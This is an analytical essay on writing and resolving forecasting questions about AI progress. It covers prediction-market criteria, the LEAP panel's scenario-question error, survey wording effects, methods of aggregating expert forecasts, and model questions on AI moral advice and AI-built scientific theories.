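The one-line criteria for *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, a market on Manifold, exclude "some obscure theorem" and technical tasks like managing fusion, and require "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field". Traders disagreed about whether AlphaFold already counted. One argued that it did, because its developers had won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize. Another thought the market should perhaps have resolved to yes already, and a third asked for clearer criteria.

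The price later stood at 86%, which could reflect different beliefs about the chance of a new discovery. If traders think there is a 60% chance that the market's creator will count AlphaFold, and a 65% chance of a new discovery if not, the price should be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.86. If they think there is an 80% chance that AlphaFold will count, and a 30% chance of a new discovery if not, the price is the same, 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds another dispute, since it is a theorem but not an obscure one.

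In Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?*, some of the criteria appeared only in the comments. One comment said the market would also resolve to yes if an algorithm sifting a telescope's nightly data found a few strange objects that led astronomers to abandon an established theory. A trader then asked about a project that uses machine learning to look for new particles. In both examples, software flags unusual data and people do the physics, which is very different from AI building a theory. Adding the telescope criterion in a comment also changed the question for traders who had already bet.

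To avoid this, a writer can test the draft criteria on past cases before publishing the question. For a question about theories, two colleagues could separately decide whether AlphaFold, the Riemann proof, Zou's hypothesis about immune cells and general relativity would qualify if a machine had produced them unaided. If they disagree about any of the four, the draft isn't ready. Careful vetting can still miss a problem. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a LEAP question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

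### Choosing the judge

A public event, such as an announcement by a named institution, is usually the easiest outcome to verify, but it involves a delay, such as the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

A prize is also easy to verify, but the winner may not be the one the forecaster cares about. Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* (deadline 2030) resolved yes without difficulty because the question was about people. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) was June 2039, with a 25% chance of a date after 2081. Those forecasters had to predict both what AI would be able to do and whether the Nobel rules would change to admit machines.

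A benchmark threshold takes little time or money to check. It works for calculations and proofs if the answer key is right, but no existing benchmark comes close to measuring theory building or moral competence as a whole.

That leaves panel resolution, in which a group of people later judges whether the event has happened. Its main weakness is that forecasters have to predict the judges' mistakes too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will build a real theory by 2030. She expects the panel to recognise a real theory 90% of the time, and to be taken in by something lesser 10% of the time if there is no real one. Her probability that the panel will say yes is

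0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

This is nearly three times her probability that AI will build the theory, so the panel's errors can outweigh a forecast of an unlikely event. Question writers can reduce these errors by requiring a large majority and by having judges vote on specific statements instead of on whether something is "a real theory".

The panel's membership can also change before the deadline. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. A future panel will settle one of the questions, and the organisers promised to recruit a new panel with the original mix of professions if that mix changes significantly.

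### LEAP's scenario question

That question caused the best-documented dispute about panel resolution in AI forecasting. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. In the moderate scenario, automated laboratories help people make rapid improvements but no revolutions. In the rapid scenario, autonomous researchers can finish years of work in days, weeks or months. The descriptions also covered novels, songs, cars and household robots.

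In December 2030 the organisers will ask the panel which scenario best matches what has happened. In 2025 they asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. The experts' average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

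Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences.

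Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30%, which is her best answer if the organisers score the squared error, as titotal reports they do. If they scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two results. Neither answer matches the 20% chance she gives rapid progress. The average share would match it if she expected the panel to vote unanimously and correctly, which is unlikely for a panel that disagrees about so much.

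Probably few panelists did this calculation during the survey. At least one superforecaster who took part later said he had misunderstood the question. We don't know how many others misunderstood it, so even with the correct wording, it is somewhat unclear what the 23% measures.

The organisers asked experts how the panel would vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote can still be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave titotal the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call any outcome rapid. Asking Bob what his peers will say gets a more useful answer than asking for his own view. A commenter on titotal's post added that researchers often ask people about others' answers to encourage honesty. These are good reasons to include the question, but they don't justify reporting the answers as the experts' own beliefs about AI.

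By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal did not think it undermined the rest of the report.

titotal suggests asking panelists how likely they think each scenario is, and then how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice. Readers mostly want the first answer, and the organisers can score the second. LEAP's question about AGI in 2026 avoids the original confusion because, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, it asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. The answer is still partly a forecast about the panel.

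Bouchard also complained that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described their view, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" could have raised everyone's expectations. Connacher Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought this scenario had already happened.

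Bouchard's view that the slow scenario was close to AGI now looks too strong, at least for software. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about three hours. But the complaint about the design is sound, because a panelist who expected no further progress had to choose the same scenario as one who expected dishwasher-loading robots. Measuring the effect of the labels would have required giving a random half of the panel a lower starting point.

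### Setting the dates

A question about a discovery needs one deadline for making the discovery and a later one for judging it. LEAP's Millennium question had only one deadline for each forecast, so a proof published in 2026 can still count as a no for 2027. Two deadlines let a forecaster predict how good AI will be without also guessing how quickly a committee will work.

It also helps to ask about several years. A single forecast for 2040 can't distinguish an expert who expects success in 2028 from one who expects it in 2039.

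### Wording the question

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task came from the answers of 1,714 researchers. When Grace and colleagues asked 774 researchers about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

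Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult examples may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although the question was about what would be feasible. Researchers could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time and randomly assigning people to each version.

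The form of the answer can also change the forecast. In the fixed-probabilities version of their survey, Grace and colleagues asked in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years version, they named the years and asked for the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers for machines that can do every task. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-years version, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

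Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. A question writer should probably also use both and publish the two results separately.

The presentation of a question can greatly change people's estimates for very unlikely events. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Forecasts of whether AI will build a major theory next year could also depend on how the question is presented.

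Who answers the question matters as well. Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 ESPAI survey took part. Of LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this difference, and the overall results hardly changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that returning to the same panel, as LEAP does, may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Repeated surveys of a panel still can't show how people who never joined would have answered.

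### Combining the answers

The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers were gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. To get the combined forecast, they averaged everybody's probabilities for each year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the event has happened by year t, and n is the number of people.

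A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points exactly. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. However, Adamczewski found that using curves that pass through all three points barely changed the combined forecast.

Using the median instead of the mean matters more. Suppose five experts give an event a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% chance by 2040. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. For 2080 they might say 10%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The mean is then 77% and the median is 95%. The mean gives more weight to optimists for early dates and to pessimists for later ones. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey and prefers the median, though with very low confidence in that preference.

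Averaging the years themselves works very badly because a few huge answers can dominate the mean. In forecasts of how many years it would take for full automation of all occupations to have a 50% chance, the mean was about 784,000 and the median was 70.

A more sophisticated method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two experts answer 1% and 10%, the result is 3.2%. If the first expert changes her answer to 0.1%, the result falls to 1.0%, whereas an ordinary average would fall only from 5.5% to about 5.1%. But a single answer of 0% would make the whole panel's result 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

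Adamczewski also merged the forecasts about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The argument for merging them is that readers will remember only one date anyway. Of seven papers that cited either forecast, six gave only the one about tasks. But the 50% date, 2073, is a compromise between two answers that nobody has reconciled, so publishing both dates would be more honest, though less convenient.

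### A model question about moral reasoning

By 31 December 2030, will a leading AI system give moral advice that blinded ethicists rate at least as highly as advice from trained ethicists, and will it also pass a consistency test? This question is meant to test whether the system gives good reasons and responds to the right considerations.

- **System.** In September 2030 the organisers choose one system and fix its version before anyone writes the cases. It gets one attempt at each case and ends each answer with a verdict. Nobody corrects its reasoning.
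- **Cases.** Hospital ethicists, social workers and others who meet moral problems at work write 400 new cases and keep them offline. Half bury the important facts among irrelevant ones, and 50 leave out something a good adviser would ask about.
- **Human advice.** Eighty people with at least five years of paid work in ethics answer five cases each, with up to two hours per case.
- **Style.** Editors put both answers to each case into the same plain style at a similar length. A second editor checks that no reason has been lost or added.
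- **Judges.** Thirty ethicists take part, five each from the Kantian, utilitarian, Aristotelian, Confucian, Islamic and Catholic traditions. One from each tradition compares each pair of answers without knowing the source. A tie counts as half a win.
- **Margin.** The system must win at least 50% of comparisons overall and at least 40% within each tradition.
- **Consistency.** For 200 cases, researchers write one version with only irrelevant changes and another with a change that should reverse the verdict. A separate ethicist from each tradition must agree in advance that the changes have these effects. The system's verdict must stay the same in 95% of the first group and reverse in 90% of the second.
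- **Settlement.** The organisers publish the cases, answers and votes. The question resolves to yes if the system meets every threshold and to no if it misses any. If the test doesn't take place, the question is void.

With 400 cases, the margin of error on the overall result is about five percentage points, so a pass is good evidence that the system's true rate is at least 45%. The organisers test only one system because testing more would raise the chance that one passes by luck. A system with a true rate of 48% has about a one-in-five chance of reaching the 50% pass mark. If five such systems took the test and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 70%.

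The 95% consistency threshold is hard to meet. If a system gives its usual verdict with probability p, two of its answers to the same case agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This reaches 95% only when p is about 97.4%, so a system whose answers vary more than that will fail even if changes in wording have no effect on it.

A pass would not settle whether ethicists are reliable judges or whether these six traditions were the right ones. Someone who agrees with Véliz would still deny that an unfeeling system had reasoned morally. The test is also too small to detect rare disasters. Even with no seriously harmful answer in 400 cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million conversations. And because the system only gives advice, the test would not show how it acts when it controls the speaker by the father's bed.

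### A model question about scientific theories

Will an AI system produce a new scientific theory by 31 December 2035 that independent experiments confirm by 31 December 2045?

- **Theory.** It states its principles explicitly, explains at least two phenomena that existing theories treat separately or can't explain, and makes a numerical prediction that differs from its best rival's. Theorems, materials, drugs and single equations fitted to data don't count.
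- **Autonomy.** People may choose a broad field, supply publicly available data and carry out experiments that the system requests. They may not choose the problem, suggest a principle or pick the best of the system's candidate theories. Within 90 days of announcing the theory, the developer publishes every prompt, run and human intervention.
- **Prediction.** The developer registers up to three predictions before anyone has the relevant data. Two teams with no stake in the system test the same prediction and publish everything they find. Both results must fit the theory, and each must have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance if the rival were correct.
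- **Novelty.** Two national academies, named when the question opens, appoint nine specialists, including four from neighbouring fields. After a six-month public search for earlier versions, at least seven must agree that no previous work contains the central principles, even in different notation.
- **Settlement.** The same nine people vote on whether the theory and autonomy rules were met, again with seven votes needed. They publish their votes and reasons. The question resolves to no if no theory qualifies by the deadlines.

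The Nobel Turing Challenge uses the phrase "fully or highly autonomously", as quoted in Scientific American. The autonomy rule is meant to replace that phrase with something a judge can check in a log. Predictions are limited to three because a developer who registered a thousand could expect about one to pass a 1 in 1,000 test by luck.

AlphaFold would fail because it contains no stated principles, and the Riemann proof would fail because it is a theorem. General relativity would meet the deadlines, since astronomers measured the bending of starlight four years after Einstein finished the theory. Mendel's laws would miss them, because the ten years would have run out in 1876, 24 years before biologists noticed his work. A longer wait would include more cases like Mendel's, but many forecasters would die before anyone could score their forecasts.

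People could still dispute how important the theory is, because a modest one about soil bacteria could meet every rule. A forecast about another Einstein would need a much stricter test. The specialists might also reject a theory because it breaks with their own way of thinking, as Kuhn would expect. An accurate model that nobody can state as principles would not qualify, although some scientists would call it a theory.

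Forecasters should give one probability that a qualifying theory will appear by 2035 and another that, if it does, the experiments and votes will favor it by 2045. A forecaster who answers 40% and 50% is giving a 20% chance of a yes. Another who answers 20% and 100% is giving the same overall chance, but she is much more pessimistic about AI and much less worried about the committee.

### Settling the question and reporting disagreement

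At the deadline, the organisers should follow the written rules even if the result looks silly. If they changed LEAP's 2027 Millennium answer to yes because AI had already found the proofs, they would penalise Mayland for reading the rules. It would be better to record the official no and report separately that AI had found the proofs.

The published forecast should show how much the experts disagree. Adamczewski recommends giving the range that covers the middle half of respondents. On the merged question about automating all tasks or occupations, this range ran from 1% to 60% for 2048. Readers can easily mistake a confidence interval for this range, but a confidence interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It narrows as more people respond, even if their level of disagreement stays the same.

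For questions about dates, organisers can also separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. The total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose one expert expects a theory in 2030 and another expects it in 2050, each with a standard deviation of two years. The total variance is 4 + 100 = 104. Two experts who both expect it in 2040, with a standard deviation of 10.2 years, would have the same average date and about the same total variance. The first pair needs to find out why they disagree, while the second needs more evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about 51% of the variation across LEAP's questions about dates.

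Some disagreement among experts is about what "moral reasoning" means, so each expert should give a probability that a system will pass the moral reasoning test and then say whether a pass would count as moral reasoning. If most say it would not, the organisers can still publish the forecast, but they should call it a forecast about advice.
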